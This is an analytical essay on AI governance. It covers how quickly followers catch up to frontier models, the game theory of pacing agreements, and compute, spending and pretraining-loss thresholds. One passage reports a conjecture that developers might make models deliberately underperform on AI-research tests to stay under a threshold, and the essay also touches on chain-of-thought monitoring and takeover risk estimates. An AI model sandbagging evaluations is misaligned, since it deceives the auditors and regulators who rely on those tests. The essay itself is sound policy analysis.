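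Smaller models lag further behind. Inkling-Small, from Thinking Machines, fits on one of Nvidia's B300 data-centre chips. When it came out in July 2026, it scored about the same on the ECI as GPT-5 Pro, which was nine months older.

The last direct estimate is from August 2025, when Epoch AI found that models that run on a single consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year or less. Gemma 4 31B, whose parameters Google published in April 2026, suggests a somewhat longer lag. At 4 bits each, its 31 billion parameters take up about 16 gigabytes, which fits on a high-end gaming card. The model scored 142.4 on the ECI, about the same as OpenAI's o1, which was released more than 15 months earlier. The 4-bit version would probably score slightly lower. One model is weak evidence of a trend, but a lag of a year or slightly more is a reasonable estimate.

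### How capability spreads

The simplest way to catch up is to download an open-weight model. Downloading does not count toward a training-compute threshold because it involves no training. The model's original developer may also fall below the threshold. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, which scored 148 in January 2026, with 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a little over half the EU's threshold.

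The owner can then improve the model through post-training, the stage after pretraining. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai as saying that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from post-training. Someone else with the same base model could attempt something similar. A threshold would cover this work only if it counted post-training and was low enough, like the treaty draft's separate limit on further training.

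Open weights may become a less reliable way to catch up. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* reports, citing the research firm RedMonk, that developers are waiting longer after announcing a model to publish its weights, increasingly for commercial reasons. Moonshot tightened its licence between Kimi K2 and Kimi K3, and Meta has moved from open models to closed ones.

Published methods leave even less trace, because both kinds of threshold measure only the chips or computation a developer uses to apply knowledge, not the knowledge itself. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a way to train a model on chips that communicate only occasionally. The startup Prime Intellect used a version of it the next year to train its own model. Even without a published method, a competitor can learn from a product that something is possible. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, 130 days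 after OpenAI's first reasoning model, and described how it had trained R1, so others could use the same method.

Distillation adds so little training compute that most thresholds don't capture it either. How much Chinese developers rely on it is disputed. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, a US science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models. Several leading Chinese developers deny that distillation explains their progress. The Decoder regards Kimi K3's weak results in hacking as support for the accusation. That would make sense if American models had refused most hacking requests, leaving little to copy, but Moonshot may simply have trained Kimi K3 less for hacking.

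There is less public evidence about theft. In 2023 someone posted the parameters of Meta's first LLaMA model online about a week after Meta began sharing them with selected researchers. In 2024 US prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing files about the company's AI chips and the software that runs them. A thief who takes a finished model uses no training compute, but a chip threshold could still apply to a thief who tries to run a large stolen model for many users.

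Thresholds capture cheaper hardware better than the other ways developers catch up, because each operation counts the same whatever its price. But chips also improve in ways that a count of operations misses. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. Each H100-equivalent therefore supported almost 1.8 times as much agent work as the year before.

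### Training spread across many sites

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two arrangements that policy debates often treat as one. In distributed training, one organisation uses several data centres that are far apart. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 this way, mainly because enough electricity is hard to get in one place. In decentralised training, many people contribute chips over the internet and no central organisation controls the run.

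Both rely on data parallelism, in which each site trains its own copy of the model on part of the data and the sites periodically combine what their copies have learned. They usually do this so often that the chips need extremely fast connections. Newer methods can cut the communication by a factor of up to 500, so an ordinary internet connection can handle it. When Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 on several continents in 2024, the sites combined their copies once every 38 minutes.

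INTELLECT-1 was far from the frontier. It has 10 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens, using about 6 × 10²² FLOP, less than a thousandth of California's threshold. It scored 100 on the ECI when the best model scored 137. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which is slightly smaller but was trained on far more text, had scored 115 four months earlier. By mid-2025, startups working on decentralised training had raised about $145 million, which is little compared with the cost of frontier development.

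A more immediate danger is that a developer could split a large run among several cloud companies so that none of them sees the total. Kryś and colleagues call this "compute structuring". If the companies shared their records, they might notice the regular traffic between sites, although a developer could vary the timing to hide it. Splitting a run does not reduce the number of chips it needs, so a good register of chips would help more than a rule based on what each cloud company reports.

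Kryś and colleagues expect the largest companies to stay ahead, because they can adopt any method that improves decentralised training and have far more chips to use it on.

### Why the leaders stay ahead

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, 2023) describes two effects of better algorithms and cheaper chips, which reduce the cost of training a model to a given level of capability. The "access effect" is that more developers can afford to train such a model. The "performance effect" is that every developer can train a more capable model on the same budget. Developers with large budgets can therefore move on to new capabilities while others reach their old ones.

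Suppose the leader always uses ten times as much training compute as a follower, and both have the same methods. The follower's lag is then:

**Lag in years = ln(leader's compute ÷ follower's compute) ÷ ln(annual growth in effective compute)**

If training compute grows fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency grows sixfold, effective compute grows 24-fold a year. A developer with a tenth of the leader's effective compute is then ln(10) ÷ ln(24) ≈ 0.72 years behind, or just under nine months. If both grow at this rate, the follower reaches each level that much later than the leader and never catches up.

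The broad pattern in 2026 fits this account well. Ten developers reached GPT-5's level within a year, while the record passed only among OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In July, Kimi K3 brought open models unusually close to the frontier. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation*, thought it had cut the gap from six to nine months, a debated figure, to perhaps three to five months. By September, GPT-6 Astra had raised the record from 162 to 166.

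The cost of staying at the frontier has also kept rising, by a factor of 2 to 3.5 a year according to Woodward and Rogoyski's *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). They cite an estimate that two countries control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier AI, and conclude that most states cannot train frontier models at the leaders' pace and should treat open-weight models as insurance. The access effect is the part of the account that is useful to those states.

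The account fits the evidence much less well if the leader is defined as the developer with the largest training run. Epoch AI's rough estimates of training compute are 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for xAI's Grok 4 and 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5, yet GPT-5 scored three points higher. Six months after Grok 4, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored about the same as Grok 4 with roughly one eighty-sixth of the compute. A sixfold annual gain in efficiency can't explain nearly so large a difference, even allowing for errors in the estimates. Moonshot may have had better methods than xAI, copied more from other developers' models, or both.

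Total computing power is a better guide to a developer's position, and OpenAI was using more than twice as much as xAI at the end of 2025. The account also depends on efficiency gains reaching everyone. Followers lag more than the formula predicts if the leaders keep their methods secret, and less if followers can copy finished models.

### Six months can mean 7 points or 14

A lag in months shows how long a follower takes to reach the leader's old level. To find out how much less capable the follower is today, we also need to know how quickly the leader is improving:

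**Gap in points = points gained per year × lag in years**

The best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. A follower six months behind is therefore 14 × 0.5 = 7 points behind. If progress doubled to 28 points a year and the lag stayed at six months, the gap would be 14 points.

A seven-point gap is about the difference between GPT-5 and Kimi K3, and a fourteen-point gap is the difference between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5.1, which came out more than a year after GPT-5. A follower with either gap could correctly be described as six months behind.

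The rate of progress has doubled before. Models without reasoning improved by about 6 points a year on the ECI, so until 2024 a six-month lag meant a gap of only 3 points. The ECI showed no sign of another doubling by September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra scored 166, almost exactly on the existing trend. But METR found that Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast on well-specified tasks, which suggests that another doubling is possible.

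Mozilla's figures give the gap in hours of work. If the best closed model can complete tasks that take a person ten hours, and that task length doubles every five and a half months, an open model 4.4 months behind can complete tasks of about 5.7 hours. If the pace of progress doubled and the lag stayed the same, the open model could complete tasks of only 3.3 hours when the closed model reached ten hours.

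Faster progress can also shorten a lag measured in months even if the gap in ability stays the same. A 7-point gap equals six months of progress at 14 points a year but three months at 28. The British institute's figures for the lag in hacking fell from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months in 2026, while frontier models were improving quickly. Open models may have narrowed the gap in ability, but the figures could also have fallen because the leaders were covering the same gap in less time.

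## Can an agreement among a few developers hold while others catch up?

An agreement among the leading developers can hold for a while, but its members gain less from it as outsiders get closer to the frontier. The AI Futures Project estimates that if the United States alone stopped advancing the frontier, China would catch up in about a year. A much longer pause would probably require China to join.

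### Why small groups cooperate more easily

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson examined goods that benefit a whole group, including members who did nothing to provide them. A trade association that wins a tax cut for its industry, for example, also wins it for companies that never paid their dues. Each member would therefore like the others to pay. Olson argued that small groups have less trouble with this because each member gets a larger share of the benefit. A member will provide the good alone if:

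**Its share of the benefit × the benefit to the whole group > the cost**

Suppose a developer loses 5 by slowing down, and its slowdown is worth 12 to the group. A developer that gets half the benefit gains 6, so it will slow down whatever the others do. A developer that gets a sixth of it gains only 2 and will not.

Members of a small group can also see who has stopped contributing. This is probably the more useful part of the argument when applied to AI. Most people who would benefit from safer AI do not own a frontier company, so even the largest developer gets only a small share of the total benefit.

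In *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1973) considered choices in which each person does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the others do, but everyone does better when more of the others cooperate. He used k for the smallest number of people who, by cooperating, are better off than if nobody had, even if everyone else refuses, although those who refuse do better still.

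### Six developers, then outsiders

Suppose six equal developers lead the field. When one of them slows down, AI becomes safer, which is worth 2 to each of the six, and the developer that slowed loses 5 in revenue and position. If m of them slow down:

**Payoff for slowing = 2m − 5**

**Payoff for racing = 2m**

| Developers that slow down | Payoff for each that slows | Payoff for each that races |
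|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | −3 | 2 |
| 2 | −1 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 6 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 6 | 7 | – |

In this example, k, the smallest number of developers that gain by slowing down when the others don't, is 3. If only two developers slow down, they lose by it, while three gain a little and six gain a lot. But a developer that leaves the full agreement gets a payoff of 10 instead of 7, so the others need a penalty of more than 3 to keep it in.

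We can now add outsiders that never slow down. While the six race, the outsiders stay behind and take few of their customers. Once the six slow down, outsiders start to reach their level, and each slowed developer loses another 2 in business for every outsider that does.

| Outsiders that have caught up | Smallest number of developers that gains by slowing (k) | Payoff for each if all six slow |
|---|---|---|
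| 0 | 3 | 7 |
| 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 1 |
| 4 | None | −1 |

With three outsiders, the agreement benefits its members only if all six take part, so any one of them can end the benefit by leaving. The temptation to leave has also tripled, from 3 to 9, if a developer that starts racing again can pull ahead of the outsiders. With four outsiders, all six would be better off without the agreement. Schelling makes a similar point about whaling, where the number of ships that ignore the quota probably matters more than the number that respect it. If enough ships hunt freely, no group of whalers can gain by limiting its own catch.

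The result depends on how much the members value safety. If each slowdown were worth 3 to every member instead of 2, the six could tolerate six outsiders. Evidence that AI is dangerous could therefore make an agreement last longer, even as rivals were catching up.

Penalties can come from outside the group. Schelling gives the example of hockey players who went without helmets because the others did. One of them told Newsweek that if the league required helmets, everyone would wear them and nobody would mind. The AI Futures Project suggests that companies could also slow down gradually if they all trusted the same outside risk assessments, with each easing off as it saw the others do so. The project calls this very fragile, because a single company could restart the race.

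### How much time the lag allows

The catch-up lag limits how long the leaders can slow down before they lose the lead. If the outsiders keep going at the leaders' old pace:

**Time until outsiders catch up = lag ÷ (1 − leaders' new pace as a fraction of the old)**

With a lag of six months, this gives:

| Leaders' new pace | Months until outsiders catch up | Delay to the frontier by then |
|---|---|---|
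| Complete halt | 6 | 6 months |
| Half the old pace | 12 | 6 months |
| Three-quarters of the old pace | 24 | 6 months |

The leaders can delay the frontier by six months in total, after which another developer determines how fast it advances. Slowing down gradually spreads that delay over a longer period but doesn't increase it.

This changes if the outsiders depend on the leaders. The AI Futures Project put the US lead over China at about four to eight months in August 2026, but estimated that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. It reasons that much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered. A halt would leave Chinese developers with nothing new to copy. Together, these estimates imply that China would advance at one-third to two-thirds of the leaders' old pace.

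The one-year figure is a judgement, since no leading country has ever halted, and it depends on how much Chinese developers copy, which is disputed. If they copy little, they would catch up during a halt in only four to eight months, the length of the existing lead. They would also catch up sooner if American companies stopped training new models but let Chinese developers keep learning from unreleased ones through theft or hiring.

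Even so, Amodei thinks that "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it to make their models safer. In an illustration from the AI Futures Project, which is not a forecast, going at full speed would raise the chance of an AI takeover from around 40% to 75%.

The project also argues that slowing down need not give China the lead. The United States could speed up again if China came close. American companies cannot yet protect their models from a determined government, so racing ahead might give China something better to steal. A country that slowed its research while urgently improving its security could end up with a larger lead.

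The project estimates that an agreement that included China could last for years or even decades. It would also be more dangerous if it collapsed, because chips that nobody was using to advance AI would have accumulated, and the former members could suddenly start using all of them for that purpose.

### The danger from states that stay out

MIRI doubts that a halt by the leading country alone would be enough, because the second-place country would catch up and carry on. It expects that making superintelligence safe may take many years, so a one-year delay would not solve the problem it is worried about. The AI Futures Project has a more modest aim for domestic pacing, which is to make the next few years less dangerous.

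States outside an agreement can weaken it without building superintelligence themselves. MIRI describes several ways this could happen:

- Researchers move abroad. Few people can advance frontier AI, so even a handful could help an outside programme considerably.
- Outside companies with no safety costs undercut companies inside the agreement, which then lobby their own governments to leave or never join.
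- Members have to pay for monitoring the outsiders. The cost is highest at the beginning, when there are few members to share it and many outsiders to watch.
- Outsiders find more efficient algorithms or build better chips, so a smaller cluster becomes dangerous.

MIRI proposes incentives to join the agreement and penalties for staying out. Members would get access to supervised computing for approved uses, and rich members would help poorer ones with the costs. Members would refuse to sell advanced chips to outsiders and would ban imports of outsiders' AI services. If an outsider still moved towards superintelligence, members would escalate from sanctions to cyberattacks and finally to seizing or disabling its hardware.

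An agreement among a few developers might hold against a state with few chips. MIRI believes that algorithmic progress in such a state would take many years to cancel out the members' computing advantage. But if the state's algorithmic efficiency grew sixfold a year, a hundredfold advantage would last only about two and a half years. A poor state working alone would presumably improve more slowly than the whole industry, especially if members had stopped publishing their research.

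It would work much less well against China, which has its own chip industry, leading AI developers and nuclear weapons. MIRI's plan therefore needs China to join early.

### What a threshold encourages developers to do

A developer near a threshold may try to stay just below it. Nvidia did this with chips, but there is no documented case of an AI developer limiting a training run to escape a rule. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below 10²⁶ FLOP, but its better algorithms are enough to explain this. A capability threshold would create the same temptation. The AI Futures Project conjectures that a company might deliberately make its models do badly on tests of AI research. It thinks auditors could probably catch this by training the models further on research tasks and having AI systems review how the company trained its models.

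A developer may also move work elsewhere. The closest documented case is Alibaba and ByteDance's reported use of Southeast Asian data centres, although they were getting around export controls rather than a pacing agreement. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei has asked the US government to crack down on this kind of remote access.

A pacing agreement could create the same problem between companies. A covered developer might pay a partner to generate training data, or to run a model through millions of practice tasks, and then train on the results. Much of the computing would happen on the partner's chips, so it would not appear in the developer's own count. The AI Futures Project raises this possibility without citing a case, and proposes that companies promise not to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' data. MIRI similarly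 worries that governments could secretly place research in countries that inspectors cannot enter.

Finally, a developer might cross a threshold on purpose to join the group. This is also conjecture, but membership could be valuable. The Hindustan Times reports that the six companies that signed the White House accord in September 2026 agreed to meet regularly to develop industry standards, which could later become law. A company outside the group has less say in rules that may eventually bind it. But those six were not selected by a threshold, and one of them, Nvidia, joined as a chip maker.

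The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty addressed this incentive with a cutoff date. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states only countries that had tested a device before 1967, so a later test could not earn a country that status. An AI agreement could likewise fix its voting members while still applying its limits to newcomers, but the newcomers might well refuse to accept duties without a vote.

### Competition law

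The complaint that a small pacing group resembles a cartel is also a legal concern. US antitrust law prohibits competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A promise by the market leaders to delay better products could violate that law, even if their motive was safety. Amodei acknowledges that some of the most useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

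Shared safety standards are probably easier to defend under antitrust law than a shared limit on the pace of development. The White House accord calls for each company to have internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee, but it does not call for any company to slow down. If Congress set the pace by law, most of the antitrust problem would disappear, because the companies would be obeying a rule rather than making a deal with each other.

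Legislation takes time, however. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as saying that companies should set voluntary standards in the meantime. They can do a good deal of this without agreeing on a pace of development, but the theory above suggests that a company is unlikely to slow down much by itself.

### Democracies first

There are three main views on who should belong to the group. Amodei would begin with companies in democratic countries and then seek an understanding with China. He still favoured this order in November, arguing that authoritarian states must not be the first to build powerful AI and that the United States should keep its export controls while it negotiates. In the example of the six developers, outsiders would take longer to catch up under the controls, so the agreement would be worth keeping for longer.

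The Chinese government took this as an attempt to hold China back. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun warned against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the state-run Global Times called Amodei's essay a Cold War playbook. The Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026) also quotes Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, who asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States kept restricting China's access to computing power.

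This question is difficult for Amodei's plan because China can hardly agree to slow down in exchange for chips if the United States has ruled out selling them. The United States could offer other things, such as limits on its own developers, but those limits would already be in place under the plan's second step.

### The United States and China together

Plan A and MIRI's treaty would avoid this problem by making China a founding member. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's scenario, objects that Plan A has no procedure for settling disagreements between the two governments. In one episode, set in 2031, a Chinese company discovers a promising way for models to keep learning on the job. Chinese regulators consider it safe but American regulators want to ban it, so the two presidents argue and threaten each other until they reach a deal. The critique argues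 that neither country is likely to put its economy at the other's mercy on those terms. It is also hard to think of a tie-breaking rule that both would accept.

The critique's other objection is that China may not want a deal. It may trail by eight months in AI models, but it leads in batteries, electricity generation and industrial robots, and its leaders may not believe that a few months will decide everything. One of the scenario's authors replied that the country falling behind usually has more reason to want a deal, and that if China caught up, the United States would want one more. This is reasonable, but both countries need to want an agreement at the same time, and the best time for one might be when neither is confident of winning.

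The US and Chinese governments have so far agreed only to talk. At a summit in September 2026, they established a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). President Trump said before the summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. President Xi said AI must always remain under human control, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). An incident channel could help build trust, but it doesn't limit anyone's research, and neither government has accepted such a limit.

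### Wide membership

*The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026), published by the Toda Institute, a peace research organisation, argues that any closed group will struggle with verification and legitimacy. Inspectors need to go where the risks are, which may not be in friendly countries, and countries are more likely to follow rules they helped write. Many developing countries have weak health systems and poor cyber defences, so they could suffer badly from AI they had no part in building. Ryan notes that the nuclear age produced a treaty and an inspection agency for rivals as well as allies, and wants the United Nations to begin work on verifying frontier AI.

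Ryan also gives the best counterexample. Countries spent a decade negotiating inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. Ryan concludes that governments should start early on verification, but the same history could equally support starting with fewer countries.

China also favours wide membership, at least officially. It has promoted a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization and further cooperation through the United Nations, according to Khaama Press' *China warns against AI "fearmongering," says rivalry threatens global AI governance*. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, called for a global compact on AI at the G20 summit in November 2025, according to The Telegraph India's *Modi urges global AI compact at G20 to curb misuse*.

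Britain made a similar proposal a year later. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact" among the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, which Britain will lead in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four guardrails:

1. People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers tell governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
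3. Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
4. AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

None of these is a limit on the pace of development. The compact doesn't need a compute threshold to define its members because the G20's membership is already defined. The G20 includes the United States and China but not Taiwan and its chip factories.

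Timing is the larger difficulty. Burnham hopes to sign the compact at a summit in November 2027, nearly a year after proposing it. The AI Futures Project thinks China would need about that long to catch up if the US halted. Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait for the summit, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. American support is also doubtful. In September, Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, as the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports.

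Past experience suggests that a large group can agree on principles more easily than on limits. At Britain's first AI Safety Summit, in 2023, 28 countries including the United States and China signed a declaration about AI risks. China did not attend the second day, which Britain reserved for a smaller group of countries "with shared values", according to the Star Tribune's *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance*. A wide agreement could help a small one by giving its inspectors access to more countries and making it harder to move work abroad. But a wide agreement seems a poor way to set the pace of AI development, since the countries with frontier developers could reject any limit and the others have little development to slow down.

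### Middle powers that want to join

Some countries outside the frontier group would rather enter it than wait for an invitation. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), written by an Oxford-led group of researchers, proposes that middle powers pool their chips, researchers and data to build frontier models together. It compares the partnership to Airbus and to CERN, the European physics laboratory. One aim is to make the members "rule-makers" in AI governance, so the plan is the clearest evidence that the prospect of a say in governance can motivate someone to build frontier AI.

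The plan also reflects a fear of dependence. A country that relies on American or Chinese models could lose access to them, but one that avoids them could fall behind economically and militarily. Abecassis and colleagues doubt that open-weight models solve this, because governments may stop developers from publishing the most capable ones.

The partners would start far behind. In October 2025, the known AI clusters in the G7 countries other than the United States had the capacity of about 79,000 H100s, compared with 231,000 in China and 1,079,000 in the United States. The European Union plans five sites with at least 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. Together these might approach the computing power that Anthropic alone was using at the end of 2025, depending on how much faster the new chips are. Abecassis and colleagues project that the cost of the leading training run will rise from about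 $500 million in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028.

However, the partners could cross a fixed threshold long before they reached the frontier. At 40% utilisation, 79,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 37 days. If that threshold defined the group, the partnership could join with a model well behind the leaders'. Abecassis and colleagues are confident that the partnership can get closer to the frontier than that, partly because 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. They also want the partnership to choose promising research directions instead of trying to match American spending.

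A successful partnership would be another developer for the leaders to deal with. It would shorten the delay their restraint could achieve if it stayed outside their agreement, and if it joined, several more governments would want a say in the pace of development. Its members would have some reason to accept a slowdown, since they want a reputation for responsible development, but they would already have spent billions of dollars catching up. They would still depend on American chips, so the United States could probably stop the partnership or set the terms on which it joined.

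## Would a different measure or a moving threshold work better?

No single measure does everything a pacing agreement needs. The best way to choose a small group is probably to measure each developer's total computing power and add a capability test to catch those who build more capable models with less of it. OpenAI's proposal to use pretraining loss has had more attention than either measure. Loss can help a developer decide when to stop training a model, but it is a poor way to compare companies.

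Researchers at the Institute for Law & AI use the term "governance misspecification" for what happens when a rule's proxy stops tracking its purpose. The old MTOPS thresholds came to cover ordinary desktop computers, which nobody had meant to control. California's threshold has the opposite problem, because most of Anthropic's 2026 models fall below the figure meant to define a frontier model. Any proxy for AI capability will drift to some extent, so it matters how fast it drifts and whether anyone has the power to correct it.

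A good measure for a pacing agreement would meet five criteria:

1. A developer knows before training whether it will be covered.
2. Outsiders can check the figure.
3. The figure tracks capability.
4. A developer can't easily change the figure without changing what the rule cares about.
5. The group stays small as the industry grows.

### A FLOP threshold that changes on a schedule

The simplest fix is to keep counting training compute and change the threshold every year. Whether it should rise or fall depends on its purpose. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would have to fall to about 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two years to keep covering the same dangerous capability. It would have to rise to 1.6 × 10²⁷ over the same two years to keep covering only the largest runs, if those runs grow fourfold a year.

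A rising or falling schedule relies on a forecast, and a forecast from 2023 would have done badly. A threshold that started at 10²⁶ FLOP in October 2023 and rose fourfold a year would now be about 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP, 16 times the estimated training compute of Grok 4, and might cover no developers. A falling schedule is no safer, because Ho and colleagues could only place annual efficiency growth between 1-fold and 50-fold.

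Progress may also come in bursts. *gw's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, argues that OpenAI's loss fell so quickly in 2026 because two years of delayed pretraining improvements arrived together. If so, a threshold that moved on a smooth schedule would have been too strict during the delay and too lax afterwards.

Anthropic prefers a single large cut to the threshold. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's post, the company has been asking since June 2026 for a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for large developers. At sixfold annual growth, a tenfold cut makes up for about 15 months of progress. Kaplan also thinks a developer could in future stay at the frontier without any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP, even if it didn't slow its research.

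### A threshold relative to the largest run

A relative threshold needs no forecast, because it moves with the leader:

**Threshold = chosen fraction × largest training run of the past year**

Kumar and Manning's forecast suggests that a threshold set at one-tenth of the largest training run would cover a fairly steady number of models each year. But the most capable developer may not have the largest run. Grok 4 used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the threshold would be 5 × 10²⁵, and GPT-5, at an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵, would only just be covered. At one-third, the threshold would be 1.7 × 10²⁶ and GPT-5 would be exempt, even though it scored higher than Grok 4. A company that trained a very large model could therefore release a stronger rival from the agreement.

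A moving threshold would also reveal information that most companies now keep secret. Developers need to know the current threshold to plan a run, so someone has to publish it, and anyone could then multiply it by ten to get the size of the leader's largest run.

A relative threshold would also enlarge the group if pacing works. Once the leaders stop increasing the size of their runs, the threshold stops rising and more developers cross it. This may be the right result, since those developers are then closer to the frontier, but the group would grow just when its members were sacrificing the most.

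### Measuring the whole developer

In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan made the main case for entity-based regulation, which applies to companies instead of models. They argue that much of the risk comes from a company's practices, such as how it protects its models from theft and uses them internally before release, and that a rule about one finished model handles these practices badly. They also argue that reasoning models have already made training compute a less reliable trigger. They suggest using a company's annual spending on AI research instead, with $1 billion as an illustration.

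The case for measuring the compute used in a company's whole research programme, rather than in a single training run, is stronger now that Anthropic has shown how small a leading developer's training runs can be. A company can shrink one training run much more easily than its whole programme.

The most serious objection is that a small company can build a dangerous model. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored close to GPT-5, though its training compute was only a little over half the EU's threshold, and a company that distils or fine-tunes someone else's model may need very little money. Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach leaves startups alone, which means tolerating some of this risk. That is reasonable in a pacing agreement, which is mainly about the leading developers, but a bad choice in a rule against helping people make biological weapons.

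Other objections are about measurement, and they affect each figure differently:

- **Revenue** is the easiest to check, because companies already report it to investors and tax authorities. But a revenue test misses companies like Safe Superintelligence.
- **Research spending** comes earlier. Accountants would have to decide whether an engineer who improves both a chatbot and an advertising system counts as AI research, and a billion dollars pays for more researchers in China than in California.
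- **Total compute** leaves physical traces in chips, electricity use and cloud bills. Auditors would also have to count work that partners did on the developer's behalf.

A threshold on total compute can also adjust automatically if it is set as a share of the world's AI computing capacity. For example, it could cover any developer that uses at least 2% of that capacity for its own frontier work. The threshold would rise as the world's stock of chips grows, and no more than fifty developers could meet it at once. By Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and xAI would all have met it.

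### OpenAI's proposal to limit pretraining loss

Pretraining loss is closer to capability than any count of chips or dollars. A base model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and its loss depends on how much probability it gave to the token that actually came next:

**Loss = average of −ln(probability given to the correct token)**

If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 means it typically gave the correct token a probability of about 40%. GPT-6.2 Astra, with a loss of 0.761, gave it about 47%.

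OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in the company's post of 22 November 2026 that developers agree on common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements". No developer would cross the first limit until researchers had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example of a milestone was a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or programs read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. The developers would then agree on the next limit.

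Pachocki argues that lower loss has brought large new abilities, often ones nobody predicted. GPT-3.5, at a loss of about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could make good use of step-by-step reasoning, and models below 0.8 became far better at mathematics and hacking. Benchmarks go out of date as models master them, but OpenAI has tracked loss for years.

A developer can also forecast loss from smaller runs and measure it throughout pretraining, and so could stop at an agreed limit before reinforcement learning turns the base model into a capable agent. A benchmark for finished products doesn't allow this. A METR researcher who posts as Tenobrus, quoted by Mowshowitz, was not sure perplexity was exactly the right measure but thought it much better than compute alone, because so much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

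Pachocki acknowledges several weaknesses in using loss as the measure. Developers use different test data, and loss doesn't correspond to any task that people care about or reflect improvements made after pretraining. No model can predict text perfectly, so loss will also level off at some unknown floor above zero, and small reductions near that floor may bring large gains in ability. A drop from 0.76 to 0.70 would cover 17% of the remaining distance if the floor were 0.40, but 38% if it were 0.60. If negotiators chose evenly spaced limits, the last step could therefore be by far the most dangerous.

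Bloomberg's *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* points out that Pachocki did not say what the first limit should be or when it should start. There may not be much time to decide. OpenAI already has an unreleased model at 0.732, and Pachocki expects the next transformative capabilities to begin at 0.70. At the rate of improvement that Cotra and Denain measured for 2026, getting from 0.732 to 0.70 would take less than three months.

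### Anthropic's reply

Kaplan welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own, but objected to basing a limit on loss, mainly because reinforcement learning raises capability without changing loss, as it did between GPT-4o and o1. A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5, which had a loss of 0.876, while allowing the more capable o3, which had a loss of 0.902. Kaplan concluded that loss tends to set a lower bound on capability but not an upper one (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*).

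This is a strong objection to using loss by itself. However, Anthropic's figures for its recent models, as 机器之心 reports them, are quite favourable to Pachocki:

| Anthropic model | Pretraining loss | Capability score (Anthropic's version of the ECI) |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
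| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model, September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Lower loss goes with a higher score in every row except the August internal model's. The table has only seven models, all from one company and a few months apart, and their reinforcement learning probably improved over the same period. Still, loss seems to be a fairly good guide to progress inside a company whose other methods change slowly. It fails as a guide when a company changes its methods a lot, as OpenAI did with o1.

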